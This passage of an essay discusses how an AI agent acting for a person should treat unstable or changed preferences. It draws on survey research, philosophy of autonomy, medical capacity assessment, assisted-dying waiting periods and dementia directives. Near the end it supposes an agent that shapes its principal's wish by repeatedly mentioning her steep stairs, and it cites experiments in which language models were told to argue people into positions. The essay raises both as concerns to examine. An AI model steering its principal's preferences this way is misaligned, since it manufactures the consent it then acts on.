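| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more facts |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Weighed many facts throughout |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | Weighed many facts, and often changed how much each one counted |

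The labels are relative, because a split at the midpoint puts about half of the participants on the less steady side however consistent they all are. When the researchers trained a small neural network on each person's choices, it still made 16 more mistakes per 100 predictions for people who were less steady on both measures than for those who were steadier on both. The gap was only 5 per 100 for a version of the language model GPT-2 that they trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more mistakes about every group.

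Some of the gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict an answer that varies by chance. But chance alone would make predictions equally bad every day. In three of four tests, predictions for the least steady group got worse as time passed after the training session, so some of these people were probably changing how they chose.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why someone's preferences changed, and that they also need to ask for reasons. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have been getting tired, in which case an AI should follow their earlier choices, or working out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow their later ones. People who kept weighing many facts may have lacked a settled view, or may have taken each case seriously.

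The reasons people give can also mislead. The researchers asked people who finished all five sessions how much each fact had influenced them. Those with steadier answers gave less accurate accounts on this measure, apparently because they listed facts they had hardly used. Their answers may have been steadier partly because they left some things out of consideration. If Ana always says "sell" because she thinks only about the stairs, her answer is steadier than it would be if she also remembered the garden, but it isn't a better guide to what she cares about.

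### What a stability score leaves out

Both kidney studies score stability in the same way:

stability = number of times the person gave their commonest answer ÷ number of times they answered

With two options, the score runs from 0.5 to 1. Suppose an agent asks Ana about the house six times and writes A for "sell" and B for "keep". The sequence ABABAB looks like wavering and AAABBB looks like a change of mind, but both score 0.5 because they contain three of each answer.

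Counting the switches helps distinguish wavering from a change of mind, since ABABAB has five switches and AAABBB has only one. But six answers are too few to be sure. Of the 20 ways to arrange three As and three Bs, two (AAABBB and BBBAAA) have a single switch. So if Ana were tossing a coin and happened to give three of each answer, she would still appear to have changed her mind one time in ten. A single switch could also mean that the roof had started to leak or that her brother had been pressuring her.

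The score is most misleading just after someone has changed her mind. If Ana says "sell" five times and then "keep" once, she scores 0.83, which looks fairly stable, and her most common answer is "sell". An agent that acted on that answer would sell the house against her latest instruction. She would have to say "keep" five more times before it outnumbered "sell".

A better measure would compare changes within one sitting with changes between sittings. Someone who gives two different answers within 20 minutes is unlikely to have had a lasting change of mind. If people's answers change no more often over several days than over 20 minutes, most of the instability is probably wavering. The kidney study repeated each of its six comparisons within every session, so its data could be used for this check. To do the same, Ana's agent would have to ask her twice in one conversation, and she would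 notice.

### Vague questions or mixed feelings?

Political scientists have argued about unstable answers since Converse proposed that many people reply to surveys without having a view. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the instability to vague questions. When he estimated the error this vagueness caused and applied the estimates to Converse's data, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared. Achen also noticed that Converse had revised the questions before putting them to members of Congress, who found the simple wording hard to answer.

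Achen's account also explains why the answers Converse collected correlated as strongly over four years as over two. If everyone's opinion stays fixed and each answer contains fresh error because the question is vague, the correlation will be the same over both periods, because no real change builds up. If both correlations are 0.4, a standard correction for error divides the four-year correlation by the two-year one and gets 1, which means that the underlying opinions have not changed.

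Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both explanations. They objected that "measurement error" only named the variation, since nobody had said what the error consisted of. They proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations, meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other, and answer a question by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Recent thoughts are more likely to come to mind, but chance also plays a part.

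One example is a teacher who was interviewed twice, a month apart. In May the teacher strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher had real reasons both times and did not seem torn in either interview.

On this theory, a person can have a definite leaning and still give unstable answers. Suppose 80% of the considerations in Ana's mind favour keeping the house. If she answers from the first one that occurs to her, she will say "keep" 80% of the time, and two of her answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If she thinks of three and goes with the majority, she will say "keep" about 90% of the time, and two answers will differ about 19% of the time. With five considerations, the figures are about 94% and 11%. Her answers become steadier although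 her reasons have not changed. An agent can therefore reduce the instability by giving her time to think, without telling her anything new.

To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey that interviewed people twice and asked what had gone through their minds as they answered. On whether the government should guarantee jobs, people whose remarks all favoured one side gave the same answer in both interviews 91% of the time. People whose remarks were evenly balanced did so 50% of the time, though there were only seven of them. The results for two other issues were similar. These results combine each person's remarks from both interviews. Remarks from a single interview barely predicted whether a person's answer would change, which suggests that people often don't notice their own conflict.

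This gives an agent grounds to record Ana's reasons as well as her answers. If she says "sell" while talking about the stairs and "keep" while talking about the garden, she may be ambivalent without realising it. The agent should then ask her about both in the same conversation.

### Chance in the person

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, challenge all of these explanations. In 53 surveys, mostly about imaginary political candidates, they asked people the same two-option question twice within a few minutes, with other questions in between. On average, 23% gave a different answer the second time. A 1948 survey implies a similar figure, so decades of improvements in question design do not seem to have made people more consistent.

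They also tested the older explanations. Improving the wording of four questions made no clear difference to how often people changed their answers. To test Zaller and Feldman's theory, they put an identical question before each of the two repeats, so that the same considerations would be fresh in people's minds both times. That made almost no difference either. But under the theory, chance can bring different considerations to mind even after the same prompt, so this experiment counts against only part of it.

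Inattention explains some of the changes. When Jenke and King gave people only two seconds to answer, their answers were about as consistent as coin tosses. Among people who could take as long as they liked, the rate of changed answers levelled off at about 22% for those who spent ten seconds or more. People who said before starting that they were very preoccupied changed their answers 13 percentage points more often than those with nothing on their minds. The agent can easily ask Ana whether this is a good moment. It should probably not test her attention with trick questions, because they can make people treat a survey as a contest.

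Jenke and King attribute much of the remaining instability to randomness in people themselves. They told participants that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four separate offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% did not always do so, and the average across eight such experiments was about half. Participants could also have split their votes to hedge, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from repeated questions.

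The 23% figure could also come from very different populations. If everyone picks their preferred option 87% of the time, a person's two answers will differ 23% of the time (2 × 0.87 × 0.13). The result is the same if 54% of people have firm views and the other 46% pick at random. Asking each person four times hardly helps to tell these populations apart, because all four answers would match for about 57% of people in the first and about 60% in the second.

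These surveys asked about imaginary candidates, and Ana has much more reason to think carefully about her own house. But if even attentive people sometimes give an answer they would not usually give, the agent should check at once that she means it after even one unexpected reply.

### Is ambivalence a fault?

Zaller and Feldman regard ambivalence as normal, but some philosophers think people should try to overcome it. Harry Frankfurt, who wrote about what makes a desire a person's own, thought people should aim to be wholehearted. A wholehearted person can still feel pulled both ways. Ana could miss her garden terribly and still sell wholeheartedly, as long as she had taken the side of selling. She is ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense only if she is on both sides, so that any choice goes against something she stands for. Frankfurt called ambivalence a disease of the will. He accepted that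 putting up with it is sometimes wise, but never thought it desirable for its own sake.

If Frankfurt is right, an ambivalent answer seems to have less authority, because it doesn't express a settled will. An agent might then try to help Ana by encouraging her to disown one of her wishes. David Velleman's reply to Frankfurt suggests that this could harm her. Velleman discusses Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. On Frankfurt's view, the man should have sided with his love and treated his hatred as alien to him. Velleman argues that he had been doing this already, and that it made him ill.

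Other defenders of ambivalence point out that mixed feelings can be accurate. Ana's stairs are getting too steep for her, and her parents planted the garden. If her feelings reflected only one of these facts, she would be overlooking something that matters to her. She also doesn't have to resolve her feelings before she can decide. People emigrate, marry and leave jobs with mixed feelings, and we don't usually discount their decisions.

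The defenders seem right about the agent's task. Frankfurt's ideal may describe a better state for Ana, but the agent needs to know only what she wants it to do. It should ask what she wants done separately from how she feels. If she says, "I'll hate leaving, but go ahead," she has given a clear instruction. If she says that she can't decide, the agent should find out when she needs to decide and leave the matter open until then.

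### When neither option is better

Ana may be torn because neither option is better than the other. The philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and he described a way to recognise such cases. Suppose Ana can't say whether selling for 300,000 is better or worse than staying, and the buyer then offers 5,000 more. If she had thought the two options exactly equal, she would now think selling is better. If she still can't say, she did not think them equal.

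Ruth Chang agrees that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but thinks people can still compare them. She calls them "on a par". In one of her arguments, Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, who is the first in a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the one before, ending with Michelangelo. A slight improvement should not suddenly make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even though neither seems more creative and they don't seem exactly equal. Other philosophers, such as John Broome, think the word "better" is merely vague in these cases.

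An agent can use Raz's test without settling this dispute. A small improvement to one option will lead Ana to choose it if she is indifferent, but probably won't if she is torn. The agent should choose for her only if she is indifferent.

If neither option is better, both "sell" and "keep" are reasonable, and a changed answer need not be a mistake. Asking again can't reveal the correct answer, because there isn't one. But a series of reasonable answers can still leave Ana worse off. Suppose she turns down 305,000 because she would rather stay, then decides a month later to sell for 300,000. She could defend each choice on its own, but together they cost her 5,000. The agent should follow each answer, but also remind her of the earlier offer before she accepts the lower one.

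Chang argues that when options are on a par, people can stop wavering by committing to one, which gives them a reason they did not have before. This resembles Bratman's view that an intention settles a question. If Ana commits to staying, the agent should stop asking.

### Earlier and later selves

People sometimes change their minds because they themselves have changed. If Ana had always wanted to keep the house and now wants to sell it, the AI agent might wonder whether her earlier wishes still count.

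Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, suggests one reason they might. He argues that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as remembering earlier experiences, carrying out earlier intentions and keeping the same character. These connections come in degrees and can weaken over time. After a great change in character or convictions, we might speak of an earlier self and a later self.

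Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who expects to inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. Years later he loses them and asks for her consent. Most people think that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him, but Parfit says that the wife might regard her promise as one made to the young man she married, who can no longer release her.

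This example does little to support preferring Ana's answer from two weeks ago, because hardly anyone becomes a different self in two weeks. Even over decades, the argument can favour the later self. Parfit also suggests that a person who makes a promise may be able to bind only her present self, so if Ana vowed at 40 never to sell, she might not be bound at 70. The Russian's wife differs because she made a promise herself. An agent should therefore be careful about promising Ana that it will ignore what she says later.

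Pettigrew proposes that a decision should take account of the values a person holds at different times. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he recalls that he spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He proposed to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) explains that each self assigns a number to every outcome to show how much it values that outcome, and the self that has to decide uses a weighted average of the numbers.

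Suppose Ana's present self gives selling a value of 70 and keeping a value of 40, while her earlier self gave selling 20 and keeping 90. Whether selling or keeping comes out ahead depends on how much weight her present self gets relative to her earlier one.

| Weight of present self | Weight of earlier self | Value of selling | Value of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 60 |

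Whoever sets the weights therefore decides whether Ana sells. In Pettigrew's theory, the person making the choice sets them. Ana might well want to honour what she once cared about, but if the agent set the weights, it would be making her decision for her. It can remind her how she used to feel about the house, but she should decide how much that matters now.

### Must a change of mind prove that it will last?

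An agent might accept all this and still want Ana's new answer to last for two weeks before acting on it. The best argument for waiting comes from cases of temptation. Pettigrew describes wanting to spend five minutes on social media, knowing that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty and will regret it afterwards. He prefers five minutes both before and after, and prefers thirty only while he is logged on. If Ana panics the night before she signs the contract and says "keep", that may be a similar answer, one she would have rejected a day earlier and would reject a week later.

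Other changes last. Becoming a parent or falling seriously ill can permanently alter what people value, and Pettigrew notes that we are then less inclined to side with the earlier preference. The agent can't tell on the day whether Ana's new answer will last. But her first answer hadn't been shown to last when she gave it either, so it would be arbitrary to require proof only for the second.

Ana may have changed her answer without changing her values. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who prefers rollercoasters at 20 and steam trains at 90. She wants physical pleasure at both ages, but by 90 rollercoasters make her feel sick. If Ana wants to stay because a close friend has just moved in next door, the agent can check whether the friend has moved in, and doesn't need to wait two weeks to see if Ana gives the same answer.

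Waiting also has consequences, because the agent has to do something in the meantime. Suppose Ana has said "sell" for six months, and on the morning of the signing she says "keep". If the agent continues with the sale until her new answer has lasted two weeks, she will lose the house before then. It should ask her once whether she means it and, if she does, call off the signing. It can do this without knowing whether she will feel the same next month, much as a doctor stops when a patient withdraws consent.

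If she changes from "keep" to "sell", the agent can also begin at once, by getting a valuation and telling the buyer that she is interested. It doesn't need to make her wait first, because a sale takes weeks and she can still change her mind until she signs.

The agent should act at once except in two cases. The first is when Ana's judgement is clouded by addiction, extreme stress or pain, which are Parfit's examples. The agent should then delay any step she cannot undo. The second is when she has asked for a delay herself, perhaps by telling the agent not to let her pull out in a panic. The agent should then remind her of what she said and ask whether this is the panic she had in mind. If she is calm and says that it isn't, most people would think she is free to release the agent from that request.

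The agent also can't assume that keeping the house is always the cautious choice. If the buyer will withdraw at noon and no one else is likely to offer as much, keeping the house may be as hard to undo as selling it. The agent should tell Ana about the deadline and ask what has changed since yesterday. At noon it should do what she says, even if she said something different at breakfast.

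## How do medicine and law use stability?

Doctors regularly meet patients who agreed to something yesterday and refuse it today, and others who keep refusing for reasons that may come from an illness. Medicine and law have rules about which of these answers a doctor must follow. Some of the rules rely on stability, but under none of them is stability alone enough to make an answer binding.

### Four abilities

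Appelbaum (2007), in *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot. Surgeons recommend amputating below the knee, but she refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her doctor has noticed her growing confused over the past year, and she now seems depressed, so he has to judge whether she is competent to refuse.

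The standard American account, which Appelbaum developed with Thomas Grisso, divides this competence into four abilities.

| Ability | What the patient must be able to do | What the doctor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing a choice | Say clearly which option she wants | Have you decided about the operation? |
| Understanding | Grasp the basic facts about the illness and the treatments | Can you tell me in your own words what the surgeon said? |
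| Appreciation | Accept that those facts apply to her | What do you think will happen without the operation? |
| Reasoning | Compare the options and give reasons | What makes keeping your foot the better choice? |

Stability is part of expressing a choice, because a patient must keep to her choice long enough for doctors to act on it. Appelbaum says that frequent reversals may indicate incapacity when a psychiatric or neurological condition causes them. *Performing capacity evaluations*, a guide for psychiatrists, goes further and holds that any patient who vacillates lacks capacity. That seems too strict, since many mentally healthy people waver about surgery.

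Keeping to a choice is never enough to make it competent. The woman might refuse the amputation every day for a month, but if she still believes that her toes are black because they are dirty, she does not appreciate her situation and her refusal is not competent.

Even a real failure of stability can be hard to interpret. *The ability to value* (Harcarik, Kim and Millum, 2024) describes a patient with schizophrenia who agrees to a pacemaker when a reassuring senior cardiologist talks to him. Over two days, he repeatedly refuses when a younger doctor tries to take him to the operating room. Harcarik and colleagues conclude that his mood is determining his choices. But his answer also depends on who is asking, and the hospital could send the senior cardiologist with him. Appelbaum similarly suggests bringing in someone the patient trusts when fear interferes with the decision, although that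 person's presence might then be part of why the patient says yes.

Appelbaum also recommends repetition for a different purpose, to protect patients from hasty judgments. A patient's mental state can fluctuate, and losing the right to decide is serious, so doctors should, where possible, assess her at two different times before finding her incompetent. Until then, they presume that she can decide. An AI agent that defers only to answers that stay the same when repeated would reverse this presumption, because its principal would have to keep proving herself.

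The presumption is weaker when the likely consequences of a choice are graver. Doctors then require more of a patient, so Appelbaum would ask the woman refusing amputation to perform relatively well on all four abilities. The judgement is also less exact than the table suggests. Agreement among five doctors who watched videotaped assessments was only 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When researchers gave doctors specific legal criteria, agreement rose to 0.46.

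### When an illness supplies the values

Anorexia nervosa, a disorder in which people starve themselves to lose weight, is a hard case for the four abilities. For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. The patients also took the MacCAT-T, a structured interview that scores the four abilities. According to *But I Don't Feel It*, a commentary on the study, the MacCAT-T missed the problems that came up in conversation. By contrast, it tends to find impairment in more patients with dementia, depression and schizophrenia than other methods do.

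Much of the trouble came from what the patients valued. Thinness could matter more to them than their health, other parts of life had lost their importance, and some saw anorexia as part of who they were. Tan and colleagues call such values pathological because they come from the disorder. A patient who holds them may fully understand the risk of death and still refuse food for the same reason months later, because her illness has persisted.

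Other patients waver. Harcarik and colleagues cite interviews in which many described being in two mindsets at once, wanting help and also wanting to run from it. A stability test would therefore raise doubts about patients who are still fighting the illness and pass those who have stopped fighting it.

Doctors could disregard values that an illness produced, but they would risk disregarding other values too. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion also values something above staying alive, and doctors respect that refusal. If they may discount a value because it seems bizarre or harmful, they may discount the Witness's too. Judging a value by its origin avoids this problem, but the origin can be unclear. *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity* points out that anorexia sometimes changes a person's identity lastingly, which makes it hard to separate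 the person's own values from those the disorder produced. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports a further objection, that some assessors reason in a circle by inferring incapacity from the diagnosis.

Most specialists do not think that a diagnosis of anorexia is enough to show that a patient lacks capacity. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* discusses a study of 70 women with anorexia, 46 of whom clinicians judged to have full capacity. Takimoto (2022), in *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, surveyed doctors who treat eating disorders and found that 23% in Japan, 32% in the UK and 35% in the US thought patients with anorexia lacked capacity.

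Harcarik and colleagues propose a fifth ability, the ability to value. A patient has it if she holds values and can bring them to mind, reason with them and act on the result. One young woman in hospital badly wanted to eat the melon her mother had brought, but when she tried, her hands shook and she could not. Her refusal did not express her values, whatever they were, so doctors can doubt her capacity without criticising what she cares about. The proposal helps less with a patient who calmly ranks thinness above survival and acts accordingly, because she seems to have all four parts of the ability, and she would also pass a test of stability.

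Patients' later opinions provide some evidence. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 29 young women who had anorexia or had recently had it. All of them thought that doctors should override a refusal of treatment to save a life, and many who had resisted treatment were grateful for it afterwards. Most did not want compulsion when life was not at risk. The study recruited through treatment centres, so it probably included few people who had avoided them, and it could not include anyone who had died. The treatment could also have produced the gratitude, as having few options can produce contentment. Still, the interviews show that a refusal can last as long as the illness and then disappear. Doctors could find this out only by treating the patient, since someone who is starving may die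 before her refusal ends.

### Asking twice for help to die

Assisted-dying laws use repetition most explicitly. In the American version, a doctor prescribes a drug that a terminally ill patient can take to end their life. Oregon's law, in force since 1997, requires a written request and two spoken requests at least 15 days apart, according to Compassion & Choices' *Statutory Waiting Period Chart*. Belgium's law requires the doctor to confirm over several conversations that the request is lasting, and adds a month's wait if the patient is not expected to die soon.

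Many American states copied Oregon's wait and later shortened it, as Death with Dignity's *Maine Passes Amendment to DWD Act* (2025) records.

| State | Original wait between requests | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 15 days | Patients unlikely to live that long are exempt (2019) |
| California | 15 days | 48 hours (2021) |
| Hawaii | 20 days | 5 days (2023) |
| Washington | 15 days | 7 days (2023) |
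| Colorado | 15 days | 7 days (2024) |
| Maine | 15 days | Can be as short as 7 days (2025) |

Newer laws set different waiting periods. Under the Illinois law, which came into force in September 2026, patients make two spoken requests five days apart. Doctors can waive the wait for anyone likely to die before it ends (NPR Illinois, *Illinois residents who are terminally ill can now end their lives*, 2026). New York also has a five-day wait but requires only one spoken request, which the patient must record on audio or video (Petrie-Flom Center, *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying*, 2026). Delaware chose 15 days in 2025, and New Jersey and Washington, D.C. still have that wait. Montana, where assisted dying rests on a court ruling, has no waiting period. Canada dropped its ten-day wait in 2021 for patients whose death is reasonably foreseeable.

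The main reason for these changes is that patients were dying or losing capacity before they could ask again. Cancer Health reports that Chris Villegas, a Californian with bladder cancer, died before his 15-day wait was over. Hospital staff had also delayed him by wrongly telling him and his wife that assisted death was illegal. An opponent of Maine's change, however, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that it removed time patients need to consider their decision fully.

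Neither side has much evidence about whether a compulsory wait changes decisions or only postpones them. The best test would compare similar patients with and without a wait, but there seems to be no such study of assisted dying. Records of requests can't replace one, because someone who asks once and never again may have reconsidered, but may also have died or fallen into a coma.

About a third of American patients who obtain the lethal prescription never take it, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. Most of them had asked at least twice and waited. Some probably died of their illness first, but many seem to have wanted the drug for the sense of control it gave them. A patient can steadily request the drug without steadily intending to use it, and a third request would not show whether they have that intention.

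### How long do wishes about dying last?

Doctors also ask patients in advance which treatments they would want near the end of life. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures on whether the answers change over time. In 17 of them, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill people than among healthy older people. They were also more stable among people who had more education or had already planned their care.

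*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after reviewing 25 later studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, more than half the patients changed their preferences at least once. Results from individual studies vary as widely. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) found that 86% of older people in Granada had not changed their preferences after 18 months. I.M. Matters (2012) reports a two-year study in which nearly half the patients were inconsistent, including some whose health had not changed.

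The studies disagree partly because researchers asked different numbers of times. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and found that the share of unstable patients was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. Suppose every patient has a settled wish but gives the opposite answer one time in ten. If researchers ask twice, 18% of patients will seem to have changed their minds. If they ask seven times, the most in any of these studies, 52% will. An agent that keeps asking until it finds an inconsistency will therefore usually find one, even when the person's wish is settled.

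Some patients were more likely to change their preferences than others, so chance doesn't fully explain the changes. In one study, those who began without a clear preference changed most. Depression, hopelessness and a recent hospital stay were also associated with change, while age and sex were not. In three of the four studies that examined it, patients' understanding of their prognosis was related to whether they changed. Explaining the prognosis would probably help such patients more than asking them again.

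The evidence is mixed on whether refusals of treatment are more stable than requests for it. Auriemma and colleagues found that wishes to forgo treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. But in one of the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed, patients who first wanted less intensive treatment were more likely to change their goals. So the law's distinction between refusals and requests can't rest on refusals being more stable.

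### Why "stop" takes effect at once

A patient in Oregon who wants a lethal drug must be capable of deciding, ask three times and usually wait. The patient can withdraw the request at any time and in any manner, regardless of mental state, and only has to do so once. Ordinary medicine also makes it easier to stop than to start, though the difference is smaller. A surgeon needs valid consent to begin and must normally stop if a competent patient withdraws it, even if the patient agreed for months and changed her mind a minute ago.

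A surgeon may cut only with the patient's permission, because her body is hers. Once she withdraws permission, he has no right to continue, however good her earlier reasons were. Wrongly ignoring a withdrawal can also do more harm than wrongly honouring one. If doctors wrongly honour a withdrawal from assisted dying, the patient can usually ask again, but if they wrongly ignore it, the patient dies. People may also agree to frightening treatments more readily if they know they can stop them.

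The argument from harm fails when a refusal is itself fatal. The woman with the gangrenous foot may die if her doctor accepts her refusal, so Appelbaum wants stronger evidence that she is competent. Even so, he does not ask her to repeat the refusal for 15 days. Doctors also can't always stop as soon as a patient refuses. A surgeon who has opened a patient's chest has to make the patient safe first.

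A harder limit concerns people who have lost capacity. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has formally told doctors not to give him a transfusion, even if he later asks for one. If he is competent when he pleads for blood, Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, although they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if an accident has deranged him, Dworkin thinks they should withhold it, because his plea cannot cancel a decision he made when he was competent.

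Dworkin's distinction explains why a competent change of mind needs no proof that it will last. His conclusion about the deranged man is harder to accept, because withholding the blood kills someone who is begging to live. Oregon's lawmakers did the opposite and let a patient without capacity cancel a request to die. Their approach makes sense if the aim is to avoid an irreversible mistake, but Dworkin wants to let people live and die by their own convictions.

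### Margo

Dworkin sharpened the conflict in *Life's Dominion* (1993) with the case of Margo, who has severe dementia. She can't recognise her family or remember her life, yet she seems very happy. Dworkin supposes that years earlier, when fully competent, she signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she ever reached this state. She now has pneumonia, which is easy to treat but would kill her if left untreated.

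Dworkin thinks doctors should let Margo die. In his 1986 article, he had already rejected the view that we respect people's choices because they usually know their own interests best. Smokers may smoke even when they think they shouldn't, so the right to decide can't depend on deciding well. He thinks the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own values. Deciding how one's life should end is an important part of that, and the decision still counts after the person has forgotten making it. In the book, he also distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether it goes well by the person's own standards. Treating the pneumonia would serve Margo's experiential interests but go against her critical ones.

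Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that doctors should sometimes disregard such a document when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life. Margo signed it without knowing what dementia would be like for her, and may have expected to be miserable. Dresser adds that not everyone cares as much about the overall shape of their life as Dworkin supposes. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, questions the assumption that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. Someone who has forgotten her past may still think that some things matter, and her current values would then deserve weight in their own right.

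Stability doesn't show whether Margo's earlier wish or her present contentment should take priority. She may have held the wish for decades, and she may now be content every day. The earlier wish is also fixed now because she has lost the ability to reconsider it, so its permanence is no evidence in its favour.

Dresser seems to be right about the case as Dworkin tells it, because nothing shows that Margo foresaw being happy with dementia and rejected that life. Dworkin's argument would be much stronger if she had written "even if I seem to be enjoying myself". Her document would then have addressed the most important fact, her apparent happiness, and doctors who ignored the document would be overruling her values rather than correcting her forecast of what dementia would be like.

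Canadian lawmakers face a version of this problem. Since 2024, Quebec has allowed people with illnesses such as Alzheimer's to request assisted death in advance. A federal bill of November 2026 would permit this in other provinces that pass their own laws, but would still exclude people whose only condition is a mental illness, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-41* (2026). Supporters argue that without advance requests, some people will choose to die early while they can still consent. Quebec's patients can withdraw their requests, but in Global News's *What is ‘advance directive’*, the bioethicist Kerry Bowman says some will have "no capacity to withdraw" by the time it matters. A Canadian rule from 2021 partly addresses this for patients near death who lose capacity after arranging a date. The doctor must stop if the patient shows refusal or resistance by words, sounds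 or gestures. This would protect Margo if she were frightened, but she might not resist if she were cheerful.

### From patients to principals

Although Ana is not a patient, her agent should presume, as doctors would, that she can decide about her house, since nobody has reason to doubt her mind. The agent can reasonably take more care over selling the house than over booking a plumber, as doctors take more care over an amputation than over a blood test. If her answers become confused, it should talk to her again on another day before concluding that anything is wrong.

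The rule that "stop" takes effect at once also suits most of what an agent does for Ana. If she tells it to stop negotiating, it should stop. But an agent may sometimes have to make things safe first, like the surgeon whose patient's chest is open. And once Ana has signed a contract, the buyer has rights that she can't cancel by changing her mind.

The rule fits less well when stopping is dangerous. In medicine, the default is to leave the body alone, but much of Ana's life depends on actions that have to continue. If she tells the agent to stop paying her house insurance, she could be uninsured by midnight. The decision is still hers, but the agent should warn her of this risk before the cover lapses.

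An agent also lacks the checks that make doctors' judgements tolerable. In Illinois, a second doctor must approve a request for assisted death, and a mental health specialist can halt the process. In other areas of medicine, patients can take disputes about capacity to court. Ana's agent would ask the questions, supply the facts and judge her competence by itself. Trained doctors often disagree about capacity after watching the same interview, so an agent that has only her messages should not declare her incapable. If it is seriously worried, it should delay anything she could not undo and ask her to involve someone she trusts.

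## Is freedom from the AI's influence a better test?

An agent that asks the questions and supplies the facts can also produce the answers. Suppose Ana's agent mentions her steep stairs every morning for a month, until she says she wants to sell the house and keeps saying it. Her answer is stable, and selling may suit her. But the agent is allowed to sell the house only because Ana wants to, and if it created that wish, it has come close to giving itself permission. Asking her again won't reveal this, because an answer the agent produced can be as stable as one she reached herself. The agent could instead examine how it influenced her answer.

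### Two philosophers with the same desires

On some accounts of autonomy, whether a desire is a person's own depends only on how it fits with the rest of her mind now. Historical accounts say its origin also matters. The philosopher Alfred Mele defends a historical account in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a story about two professors. Ann works very long hours because, over many years, she has come to care about philosophy more than almost anything else. Beth is just as talented but prefers a more varied life. Their dean wants more work from Beth and hires brainwashers, who study Ann and secretly give Beth the same values. Beth wakes up eager to work, and when she reflects on her new values, she approves of them completely.

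Ann and Beth now have identical desires, hold them equally firmly and would state them to anyone who asked. Yet Mele concludes that only Ann is autonomous in her desires, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life. Beth never weighed philosophy against what she gave up for it.

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) relies more on the person's own verdict. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist how it developed, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her acceptance counts only if she is minimally rational, isn't deceiving herself, and nothing has impaired her ability to reflect. Without that last condition, Beth's desires would count as autonomous if the brainwashers also made her content to have been brainwashed. To apply this account, the agent could show Ana a record of the remarks it made about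 the stairs over the month. If she is glad of the reminders, "sell" may still be her own answer. If she is appalled, it is not, however steadily she has given it.

The obvious objection is that everyone's desires have outside causes. Ana loves the garden because her parents planted it, and she didn't choose her parents or her childhood. Harry Frankfurt concluded that if a person now identifies with her desires, it doesn't matter whether they came from chance or from someone else's design.

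Defenders of historical accounts can reply that these accounts rule out only certain kinds of cause. When a friend argues that Ana should sell, the argument influences her only if she finds it convincing, and a bad argument may fail. Brainwashing would have worked equally well in favour of either choice. The distinction is less clear for upbringing, since a small child can't assess much of what her parents teach her, and Ana may have loved the garden before she could question it.

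But the agent can check its own influence without deciding whether her love of the garden is autonomous. It is responsible for what it said to her, and it has a record of that. This is a smaller and less intrusive task than tracing the history of all her desires.

### How far do AI conversations move people?

Concern about an AI's influence is reasonable because talking to an AI can change people's minds. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

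Larger studies of political opinion followed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 language models. The models were told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points, about 40% more than a written message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of that effect remained.

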